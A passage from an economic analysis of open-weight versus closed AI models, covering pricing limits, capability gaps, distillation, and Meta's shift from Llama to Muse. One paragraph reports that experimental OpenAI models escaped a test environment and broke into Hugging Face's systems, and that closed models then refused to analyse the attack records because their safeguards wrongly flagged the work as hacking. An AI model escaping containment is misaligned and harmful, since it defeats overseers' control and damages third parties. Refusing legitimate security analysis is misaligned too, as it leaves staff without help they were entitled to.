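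Use of open-weight models is even harder to measure. Lambert (2026) calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?*. The host Fireworks says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day to customers running customised models. OpenRouter's entire traffic was about 30 trillion a day in November. Open-weight models may therefore have a larger share of tokens than surveys suggest, though probably still a small share of the money.

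### What puts developers off

A survey that Mozilla published in 2026 with the research firm SlashData shows why trying an open-weight model doesn't always lead to relying on one. Of the developers surveyed, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, including the half who used both. These figures count people rather than spending, so a student using a free model on a laptop counts as much as the head of a bank's software team.

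Among 954 professional developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes the gap to a lack of good tools for running open models rather than a lack of money, because larger companies did no better with open models than smaller ones. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problems with open models.

High computing costs were the most common complaint about open models, but 26% of developers cited security, privacy or compliance, 22% a lack of specialised support, and 18% difficulty evaluating or comparing the models. Only 12% reported no major challenges. The share citing security, privacy or compliance ranged from 18% in Greater China to 39% in South Asia. The figure for China may be low because local companies make most of the leading open-weight models.

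The daily work of keeping an open model running seems to drive developers away more than cost does. Mozilla compared developers who had given up on open models with developers who still used them, in a sample of 1,410. Cost and compliance were common complaints, but both groups mentioned them about equally often. The developers who had left were more likely to mention operational problems.

Sellers of closed models do most of this work for their customers. They also usually provide an independent security audit, support for US health data rules, and an option for the seller to keep none of the customer's text. A company that runs an open-weight model itself has to arrange all of this, but it can instead pay a cloud company to host the model and take over much of the work. Cloud companies therefore benefit from the difficulties that developers describe, as closed developers do, and small hosts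 can benefit too if customers trust them.

### Reasons to choose an open-weight model besides price

Some companies choose open-weight models even when a closed model would be easier to use. According to the World Economic Forum's article, open weights let a hospital keep patients' records on its own machines, a company change hosts without changing models, and outside researchers test a developer's safety claims. The article's author works for Reflection, an AI company that signed a public letter in favour of open weights.

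Continuity of supply is another reason to choose open-weight models. Export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for three weeks, until July 1, 2026. When it returned to Vercel's gateway, its volume recovered to almost exactly its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. Many earlier customers had apparently switched to something else. A government can restrict open-weight models too, although copies already on users' machines would still work. Mozilla notes that Washington considered a ban in 2026 before deciding against it.

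The developer of a closed model also decides what the model will refuse to do. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. When Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate, leading closed models refused to analyse the records of the attack because their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as hacking. The staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, according to the World Economic Forum.

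The economist Christian Catalini argues that companies first try open-weight models because they are cheap but keep them for the control they provide. In *AI시장, 세 갈래로 쪼개지고 있다* (2026), a Korean newspaper column whose title means "The AI market is splitting three ways", he compares AI developers to Amazon. In 2017, Walmart told some of its technology suppliers not to run their work for Walmart on Amazon's cloud. The service was excellent, but Walmart did not want to fund its most dangerous competitor. Developers of closed models now sell finished products for programming, finance and law, so some of their customers are also funding a competitor.

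Developers of closed models have responded by promising not to store customers' data or train on it, and by offering their best models inside the cloud a customer already uses. Catalini replies that such promises protect the data but still leave the supplier free to raise its prices, retire the model, tighten its rules or launch a competing product.

Catalini expects routine work to use most of the world's tokens but earn little per token, while the best closed models keep the hardest tasks. He thinks the most valuable work will go to open-weight models that companies train on their own records and expertise. Much of the spending on those models would go to computing, data systems and security rather than model fees, which would favour cloud companies and chip makers over sellers of closed models. Catalini gives no figures for this forecast, but demand for customised models already appears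 large, given that Fireworks reports 40 trillion tokens a day.

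## How far do free models limit what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can charge?

Buyers who prefer a closed model will still switch to an open-weight one if the price difference grows too large. Open-weight models can therefore reduce what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn even from customers who never use them, by limiting the prices those customers will pay. The limit depends mostly on how much better the closed models are.

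### Google's "no moat" memo

A leaked memo from inside Google made this danger famous when Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Fortune (2023) identified its author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", the word investors use for a lasting advantage that protects a company's profits from competitors.

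Weeks earlier, someone had leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model, and outsiders were improving it with a method called low-rank adaptation. It trains a small set of extra numbers instead of changing all of a model's weights. An update cost about $100 and took less than a day, and people could build on each other's updates. Sernau expected these cheap updates to add up and overtake giant models that their owners had to retrain from scratch. He doubted that Google could keep its methods secret, since its researchers kept leaving for competitors. He wrote that Google could try to keep its secrets "while outside innovation dilutes their value" or learn from the outsiders. He thought customers would not pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good.

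SemiAnalysis, which published the memo, disagreed with it. So did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in an interview with The Verge that techyes.pages.dev reproduces.

Sernau's evidence about quality was weak. He wrote that the best open models were already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT, but one of the comparisons he relied on used GPT-4 as the judge, a method he called suspect. SemiAnalysis later scored OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75.7 and Llama 2, which Meta released after the memo, at 39.9, on a scale where the best result of the period was 100. Open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-4o. DeepSeek roughly matched GPT-4o that December.

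He was also wrong about how open models would improve. The strongest ones are now giant models that well-funded companies train from scratch, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. But his conclusion about prices requires only that free models be good enough for some customers to switch to them, even if they aren't as good as paid ones.

### The most a closed developer can charge

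The argument can be written as a limit:

closed price ≤ open price + worth of the extra quality + switching cost

All the terms refer to the same amount of work. The switching cost is a single expense, so the buyer spreads it over all the work it expects to do with the new model. Suppose the open-weight model costs 16, the closed model's better answers are worth 60 to the buyer, and switching costs 10. The closed developer can charge at most

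16 + 60 + 10 = 86

If the open-weight model improves until the extra quality is worth only half as much, the limit becomes

16 + 30 + 10 = 56

The price falls by 35%, but profit falls further. If the closed model costs 20 to run, the developer's margin drops from 66 to 36, and it has to sell 1.8 times as much to earn the same profit. If the hosts of the open-weight model cut their price from 16 to 12, the limit on what the developer can charge falls only from 86 to 82.

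Customers value quality differently, but a developer usually has one list price for all of them. Suppose extra quality is worth 60 on half the work, which is hard, and only 10 on the other half, which is easy. The developer can then charge at most 86 for the hard work and 36 for the easy work. With 100 units of each, it makes a profit of 6,600 by charging 86 and selling only the hard half, or 3,200 by charging 36 and selling both. It therefore keeps the high price and loses the easy work to free models.

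As the open-weight model gets better at hard work, the closed developer at first lowers its price gradually. Once its own model's extra quality on hard work is worth less than 26, the developer earns more by serving everyone, so it cuts the price from about 52 to 36 in one step. A closed developer's prices could therefore stay fairly high for years while it loses most of the easy work, and then drop suddenly.

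In Amazon's tests of Ergo, Claude Opus 5.5 failed on about 20 fewer tasks per hundred than Ergo. If each failure costs $100 to repair, that extra quality is worth about $20 a task, and Anthropic could charge about $21 before counting any switching cost.

An open-weight model limits what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can charge only if customers can get access to it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights are public, other companies can host the model and add capacity, but they need chips too, and chips were scarce in 2026.

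Other closed models also limit what a developer can charge. If a closed rival charges 50, and the developer's own model is worth 15 more than the rival's, the same formula gives a limit of 50 + 15 + 10 = 75. This is below the 86 that the open-weight model alone would allow, so the free model could disappear without directly affecting the price. If the open-weight model improves and its limit drops to 56, the developer can charge at most 56. A fall in closed models' prices therefore doesn't by itself show that free models caused it.

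### How large is the capability gap?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, by finding the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high as each open-weight model on a capability index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

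This measure grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. Comparing models at release is therefore fairer, and by that comparison the gap has not steadily narrowed. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 130 days in 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. Dborin forecast in *Prediction* that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026, but Raschka found a three-month gap that day.

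Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on its own index, similar to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months.

In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind the frontier as of October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers slightly older models. It puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind. Leading open-weight models were six to ten months behind for most of 2025.

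*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the private results are probably closer to what a business would find on its own work. Closed developers may therefore be able to charge more than popular rankings suggest.

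Scores can also change quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another index when Moonshot announced it in October, ahead of three leading closed models and three points behind Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on that index, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Newer closed models had come out by then, but the index itself also seems to have changed, because Kimi's own score had fallen to 47.

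No index measures how much money the extra quality is worth. A three-month difference is worth nothing to a company that uses a model to sort emails, because older models already did that well, but it can be worth a great deal to a company that gives an agent a week's worth of programming work.

### Prices fell before free models caught up

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. The lease summary described earlier would have cost 24 cents at those prices, and 4.5 cents with GPT-4o in May 2024. Open models are very unlikely to have forced this cut, because by SemiAnalysis' scores they had not yet caught up even with GPT-3.5 Turbo. More efficient models and chips had made answers cheaper to produce, and OpenAI already competed with other companies that sold closed models.

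By November 2025, the same summary cost 1.75 cents with GPT-5. The actual saving since GPT-4 was smaller than the difference between these prices, because GPT-5 also writes reasoning that customers pay for as output.

By the summer of 2026, open-weight models were close enough to closed ones to matter for pricing. The table shows the closed models' prices on July 17, from PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), and the price of Kimi K3, from Bochinski's *The Kimi K3 Moment* (2026).

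| Model | Developer | Type | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | Closed | $4.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | Closed | $6 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | Closed | $6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Closed | $12 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | $15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Closed | $25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | $30 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Closed | $50 |

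Four closed models cost less than Kimi K3, so buyers who wanted something cheaper than Claude did not need an open-weight model. Much cheaper open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, were also available, but they were less capable than Kimi. Bochinski, a programmer, ran Kimi K3 alongside Claude on everyday coding and could not tell the results apart. Claude's extra quality is worth nothing to a customer like him, and the trouble of switching is the only reason to pay its higher price.

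Between July and October, the price per million output tokens fell from $15 to $10 for Moonshot's best model, from $25 to $20 for Anthropic's Opus models, and from $30 to $10 for OpenAI's Sol, although OpenAI had by then added a stronger model, Astra, above Sol in its range. Willison notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol in October and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

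OpenAI and Anthropic were already charging the lower prices when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, so that model did not cause them, though Kimi K3 may have contributed. Moonshot also had to set a price that would attract customers from GPT-6.1 Sol, so closed models limit what an open-weight developer can charge too. Phillips attributed the 2026 price falls to both cheap open models and the price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, but list prices don't show how much each contributed.

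Anthropic disclosed that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the reason. If usage had been the same without the reductions and discounts, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. This overstates the loss, because some customers probably used more at the lower prices.

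### Anthropic kept growing

If free models severely limited what closed developers could charge, Anthropic should have been one of the first affected, since it depends on business customers and has some of the highest prices. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) reported that companies were starting to object to their bills. One had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating".

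In the following quarter Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion. Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that its customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who had left. Some of them certainly moved easy work to open-weight models, but together they gave Anthropic far more new work than they took away.

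Profit is a better test than revenue, and Anthropic's results were mixed. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Excluding share-based pay and a charge for matching employees' donations, it made an adjusted profit of $2.46 billion. That adjusted profit fell from 19% to 15% of revenue.

Anthropic attributes most of the decline to the cost of computing. It spent about $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. It would have had to spend part of that anyway, but even a 20% premium would exceed the $600 million it gave up through lower prices. In late 2026, a shortage of chips was probably hurting Anthropic's profits more than cheap competition.

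Over a longer period, its finances have improved greatly. Computing and infrastructure cost it about $9.9 billion in the quarter, or 58% of revenue. Based on the growth rates in Caijing's report, the same costs were about $2.1 billion a year earlier, or 150% of its $1.4 billion revenue. If its prices were collapsing towards the cost of computing, these costs would be taking up a growing share of revenue.

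### Why did OpenAI stall?

OpenAI's results look more like what Sernau predicted. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that this was about 20% below the company's own expectations. Earlier reports of about $70 billion were too high, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, so revenue had not fallen from that level.

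*OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters. Insiders said it then stalled because customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI also made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, more than the $12.5 billion in quarterly revenue that an annualised $50 billion implies.

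Most of Forlini's explanations involve closed competitors. Early users disliked GPT-6.2, and one recommended Claude Opus 5.5 over it for programming. Google's new Neon model was gaining users, and Anthropic had already won many business customers. Forlini also mentions Ergo, but Amazon released it on December 1, after the period when OpenAI's revenue was flat.

Free models may still have played a part. Their share of tokens on Vercel's gateway was still rising in October, and a customer who sends new work to DeepSeek has no reason to spend more with OpenAI. But Anthropic sold to many of the same kinds of customers at higher prices and grew by 47% in the third quarter, when open-weight models were already spreading fast. The difference between the two companies therefore comes mostly from their own products. Both might have earned more without free models, but we can't tell from their accounts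 how much more.

Google earns most of its money from advertising and runs its models on its own chips, so it can tolerate low token prices better than OpenAI or Anthropic can. It also helps to push those prices down. In July it charged less than half as much for Gemini 3.1 Pro as Anthropic did for Opus.

### Can closed developers keep their lead?

So far, closed developers have kept reopening the gap with open models, which Sernau assumed would close once and stay closed. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. The price of a task falls sharply once an open-weight model can do it, but by then closed developers are selling models that can do newer tasks.

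How often a developer releases a better model affects what it can charge. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on tests halves in six to twelve months. Suppose the extra quality in the earlier example halves in value every six months, and each new release restores it to 60. If the developer releases a model every six months, its price limit falls from 86 to 56 between releases and averages about 69. With a release every three months, the limit falls only to 68 and averages about 77.

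Part of the higher price covers the new round of training that every release needs. Free models may therefore hurt closed developers mainly by forcing them to keep spending, even if prices don't fall. A company with a secure monopoly could train its next model when it liked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, says the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own research. This suggests that Anthropic doesn't regard its present lead as safe.

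Hard tasks also support high prices because small differences in reliability add up. PitchBook argues that the price of a token says almost nothing about the cost of a task, since an agent works in a loop and may fail. For example, an agent has to get 50 steps right in a row. An open-weight model succeeds at each step 98% of the time and a closed one 99.5%. The open-weight model completes the whole task in 36% of attempts and the closed one in 78%. Each attempt costs $1 with the open-weight model and $5 with the closed one, and a person spends $10 worth of time checking the result. If a failed attempt has to start again from the beginning, the average cost of a success is

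- open-weight model: ($1 + $10) ÷ 0.364 = $30.21
- closed model: ($5 + $10) ÷ 0.778 = $19.27

The closed developer could charge up to $13.51 per attempt before the open-weight model became the better choice. But if the open-weight model's success rate at each step rose from 98% to 99%, that limit would fall to about $4.15, and the closed model would be too expensive at $5. A modest improvement in a free model can therefore eliminate the advantage that makes hard tasks profitable for the closed developer.

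If models became interchangeable, a closed developer might still make money by selling products built on them. PitchBook says that Anthropic's real protection from competitors is Claude Code, its programming tool, which businesses have built so deeply into their systems that they keep it even when they change the model. It puts the tool's annual revenue at $2.5 billion and growing. That would be about 5% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so unless the figure was badly out of date, most of the company's income came from elsewhere. OpenAI told Fortune that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly", and advertising income depends more on how many people use ChatGPT than on the price of tokens.

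In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive, automated work, while closed developers may stay ahead in areas where they can train on feedback from their own users. He thinks the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on technical ability.

### Distillation

Closed developers complain that some competitors shorten the lead by copying from them through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It doesn't need the stronger model's weights. The answers give the weaker model examples of good work that it would otherwise have to discover through long and expensive trial and error. Companies also distil their own large models into small ones, which is uncontroversial.

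In an early case from Sernau's memo, Vicuna's makers trained the model for $300, partly on conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. Using these conversations avoided OpenAI's restrictions on automated access.

The practice has since grown far larger. Anthropic told a US Senate committee in June 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team had conducted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts over 44 days. Each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy customer might have, which helps explain why such operations are hard to spot. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, they would have cost about $1.4 million at $25 per million tokens, far less than the cost of training a leading model.

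Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against distillation in a July 2026 statement on the company's website. He wrote that it lets Chinese developers build much better models than their limited supply of chips would otherwise allow, and can bring them within a few months of the leading American ones. He wanted the government to act against industrial-scale distillation, but denied wanting a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His stated concern was national security, but a crackdown would also protect Anthropic's income.

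Many technology companies had just signed a letter in favour of open weights. The letter also defended distillation as a widely used technique, which was the only part Willison found surprising. Amodei and the signatories are closer than they seem, since both think targeted legal and commercial rules should deal with any abuse. Those rules would be difficult to enforce. According to TNW (2026), Amodei admitted that a developer can often identify the accounts responsible only after much of the copying has taken place.

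Distillation could weaken the incentive to invest by giving developers less time to earn back their training costs. Suppose a developer spends 3,000 on training a model and sells 10 units of work a month, each of which costs 20 to supply. While its model is ahead, it charges 86 a unit and earns 660 a month. Once an open-weight model is just as good, the developer can charge only 26, the open model's price plus the customer's cost of switching, and it earns 60 a month.

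| Length of lead | Earnings in six months | Training cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3,960 | 3,000 | Gain of 960 |
| Five months | 3,360 | 3,000 | Gain of 360 |
| Four months | 2,760 | 3,000 | Loss of 240 |

If the developer expects a lead of only four months, it will not train the model, and others will have nothing to distil. Customers gain from each cheap copy but could lose later if fewer companies train new models. Patents are meant to solve the same problem in other industries, but they also keep prices high while they last.

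It is uncertain how much distillation shortens the lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released, but nobody outside Moonshot can tell how far behind it would have been if every developer had trained only on its own data. Chinese developers also employ skilled researchers and publish methods that their competitors can learn from.

Investment has also continued. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, mostly for computing. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash during the year, according to Forlini, although it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Both companies are evidently betting that they will stay far enough ahead for long enough to earn the money back.

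## What have Meta, OpenAI and Google gained from the models they gave away?

Meta published its Llama models from 2023 to 2025, although it had no cloud business to sell access to them through. Nearly all its revenue comes from advertising on apps such as Facebook and Instagram, so a model is useful to Meta mainly as part of other products. OpenAI and Google give away weaker models than the ones they charge for, and in 2026 Meta began to do the same.

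### Zuckerberg's case for publishing Llama

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that Meta must never depend on a competitor's closed technology, because the competitor could restrict what Meta built. He expected outsiders to improve Llama and make tools and chips that suited it, and he thought Llama could become the industry's standard, as Linux had for servers. He noted that Meta did not sell access to models, so publishing them did not undercut its income.

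Meta's worry about dependence came from its experience with phones. On an earnings call in July 2023, Zuckerberg complained that Apple's rules stopped Meta from adding features it wanted to build (Meta, 2023). But a company can avoid depending on a rival's model by training its own, without publishing the weights. Meta's assistant, Meta AI, ran on Llama and later on the closed Muse Spark, and Meta controlled both equally. Publishing protects Meta only indirectly, by helping to keep open models good enough that no closed developer can dominate. Chinese developers' open models now provide that protection whether or not Meta publishes its own.

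### Did outsiders improve Llama?

Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that outsiders had already found ways to run the first Llama more efficiently, for example by storing its weights with less precision. He hoped this would eventually reduce what Meta spent on data centres. Meta planned to invest up to $65 billion in 2025, according to The Daily Star's *Meta’s Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals*, and its generative AI group had a budget of just over $900 million in 2024. Saving even 1.4% of that investment would have covered the group's 2024 budget.

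Zuckerberg did not put a figure on the savings. In late 2024 he told investors only that openness "makes our products better", as TechCrunch reported in *Meta has revenue sharing agreements with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (2025). Jamison and Yu's estimate of Meta's short-term return from openness was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Meta could also have used the same efficiency methods if outsiders had developed them on another company's open model.

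Some of the best-known outside work on Llama mainly promoted other companies. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained two Llama models on answers from its own R1 model and published them to show how well R1's reasoning could be passed on to smaller models. Meta could learn from the result, and so could OpenAI and Google.

Zuckerberg had also expected openness to help Meta recruit, since good researchers like to work where the tools they already use are made. But by June 2025 Meta had fallen behind, and it hired Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, in a deal valued at $14 billion, according to Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*. Llama may still have helped with recruiting, since other companies were also paying heavily for researchers, but it evidently hadn't brought Meta the team it wanted.

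### Did Llama become the standard?

Meta counted a billion downloads of Llama by March 2025, although one user or automated system can download a model many times. Llama 4 disappointed many developers that April, and Chinese models took over much of Llama's role. Vercel listed four main open-weight developers on its router in July 2026, and all four were Chinese.

The software that runs open models became standard. The programs vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp all run Meta's latest open model, as well as models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. A host can therefore replace one open model with another without rebuilding its systems, so the developer of a popular model has little hold over its users. Linux was harder to replace because programs written for it did not automatically run on other systems.

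Meta did create a lasting standard with PyTorch, a free toolkit for building and training models that it handed to an independent foundation in 2022. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes tools for fine-tuning Meta's new model and running it faster. But PyTorch was widely used years before Llama existed, so its success is better evidence for the value of sharing tools than of sharing weights.

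### Meta's share of other companies' Llama sales

Llama's licence required the largest companies to ask Meta for permission. Zuckerberg said on the 2023 call that the rule was aimed at companies with public clouds. He thought Meta "should get some portion of the revenue" if Microsoft, Amazon or Google resold Llama. Meta had already begun making such deals, though he didn't expect much from them in the near term. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said Llama would not produce a separate line of revenue in the accounts.

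A year later, Zuckerberg's letter did not mention this income. It became public through *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit in which thirteen authors accused Meta of training Llama on pirated copies of their books. A passage unsealed in March 2025 showed that Meta received a percentage of what companies hosting Llama earned from it. *Order on Sealing Requests* (Chhabria, 2025) allowed Meta to keep its partners' names secret, and the news reports on the filing give no amounts.

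A rough calculation suggests the payments were modest. By Menlo Ventures' estimates, companies spent about $1.5 billion in 2025 on access to models from developers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If Llama had earned all of that and Meta had taken a fifth, Meta would have received $300 million. Llama was only one of many models in that group, so its real share was smaller. But Menlo left out some payments to hosts, and Llama's revenue would come from payments of that kind.

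### What Meta spent and what it hoped to earn

TechCrunch's *Meta forecasted it would make $1.4T in revenue from generative AI* (2025) reports that Meta's generative AI budget could exceed $1 billion in 2025, after more than $900 million in 2024. The figures exclude the data centres and chips for training and running the models. They became public because Judge Vince Chhabria refused to keep Meta's spending and revenue estimates secret. Meta had also discussed spending more than $200 million on licences for training data, including about $100 million for books, before it turned to pirated copies.

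Meta expected far more in return. In June 2024, a month before Zuckerberg's letter, it estimated that generative AI would bring in more than $2 billion in 2025, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Meta forecasts AI will rake in $460B to $1.4 trillion in revenues* (2025). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) gives the forecast as $2 billion to $3 billion for 2025 and $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over the following ten years. Starting from $2.5 billion, annual revenue would have to grow by about 50% a year for the ten-year total to reach even $460 billion.

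These sums don't measure what Meta earned by giving Llama away. In one part of the ruling Chhabria attributes them to generative AI in general, and in another to Llama. TechCrunch notes that the papers don't define a generative AI product. On the 2023 call, Zuckerberg described AI features that would adapt advertisers' images, help Meta's engineers write code, and answer customers' messages for businesses. He thought automatic replies could spread business messaging to countries where paying people to reply is too expensive. Meta could have earned money from all of these with a closed model.

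Meta would gain more from a small improvement to its advertising business than from fees paid by companies that host its models. Its advertising revenue was about $160 billion in 2024, so a 0.6% increase would have exceeded its generative AI budget for that year. But that increase would come from using the model. Publishing the model would contribute only if outsiders' improvements to it made the advertising better.

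Both sides in the lawsuit had a reason to present the numbers their own way, because commercial use can weaken a defence of fair use, the rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The authors' lawyers stressed the forecasts, while Meta was more modest. *Plaintiffs’ Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes Meta's statement that "it hopes one day to recoup its significant investment" in Llama. So two years after the first release, Meta was not arguing that Llama had paid for itself. Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim in June 2025, mainly because the authors had not shown that Llama harmed the market for their books.

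### From Llama to Muse

Meta started selling access to its models directly around the time Llama was losing ground. At its first conference for Llama developers, in April 2025, Meta previewed a service that would let them send requests to the model (Huang, 2025, *Meta Plays Catch-Up, But Is It Working?*). In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's new team, and kept its weights private.

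By July 2026 the service was called the Meta Model API. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, found that Meta had also dropped its rule that developers with more than 700 million monthly users needed special permission. Meta can accept its largest rivals as customers on these terms because they pay for every token and never receive the weights. Meta was now selling access to its models, so Zuckerberg's argument that it had no such sales to protect no longer applied.

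Meta's own products also came to depend on Muse. In September 2026 it launched an agent, also called Muse, that has its own computer and carries out tasks for its user around the clock, according to Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*. In The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, Zuckerberg criticises labs that train more advanced models without releasing them at all, though he adds that Meta doesn't publish everything either. These positions are compatible because a company can sell access to a model without releasing its weights, but Meta had promised more than access in the 2024 letter.

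Meta then returned to open weights, on terms that varied by model. Its small Muse Glimmer model has 30 billion parameters and is licensed under Apache 2.0, which Willison considers a clear improvement on the old Llama licences. On October 12, 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model, without weights. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Wang mentioned security and performance when discussing Meta's choices.

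Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them for each token and can take in a million tokens at once. Customers can get the weights through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Hugging Face (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). The model comes with a new licence, whose "limited commercial terms" let many developers use it for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). "Many" implies that some companies have to pay or negotiate.

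### Selling the best model and giving away the next one

A company with two models loses little money by publishing the weaker one if an equally good free model already exists. In the earlier pricing example, an open-weight model costs 16, switching costs 10, and a closed model is worth 60 more to the buyer, so the closed developer can charge up to 86. Suppose the developer sells 100 units of its best model, and each unit costs it 20 to supply.

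| What the company publishes | Most it can charge for its best model | Profit on 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| A model no better than the best free one | 86 | 6,600 |
| A model that halves its best model's extra quality | 56 | 3,600 |
| Its best model | 26 | 600 |

In the top row, the company also loses any sales of the weaker model. With an equally good free model available, it could have charged at most 26 for the weaker model, which would bring in 600 on another 100 units. Publishing is therefore worthwhile if it attracts enough new customers for the best model to make up for that loss. Under the Harvest strategy, a developer opens the same model it charges for, so it depends on customers preferring its own hosting. A company that keeps its best model closed doesn't depend on that preference, because nobody else can host the model.

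Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from the United States, but did not claim that it beat the best Chinese ones. For customers who are willing to use Chinese models, the release therefore did little to limit what Meta can charge for Muse Wonder. For customers who refuse them, it probably reduced what Meta can charge, but Amazon's Ergo overtook Muse Spark Open less than seven weeks later and would have had the same effect, so Meta would soon have lost much of what it gave up by publishing the model anyway.

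It is harder to tell whether the strategy sends paying customers to Muse Wonder. A developer who has built an application on Muse Spark Open may find it easier to upgrade to Muse Wonder than to switch to a competitor's model, but the same standard software that made Llama easy to replace also makes Muse easy to replace. Meta's announcement gives no figures for such upgrades.

Meta can earn money directly from both its closed and its open models. Muse Wonder is available only through Meta or partners it licenses. In July, Meta charged $4.25 per million output tokens for Muse Spark 1.1, another closed model, but the price doesn't show how much Meta sold. Seven companies, including Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq, offered access to Muse Spark Open on the day of its release. Meta didn't say in its announcement whether they pay it a share of their revenue, as some hosts of Llama did.

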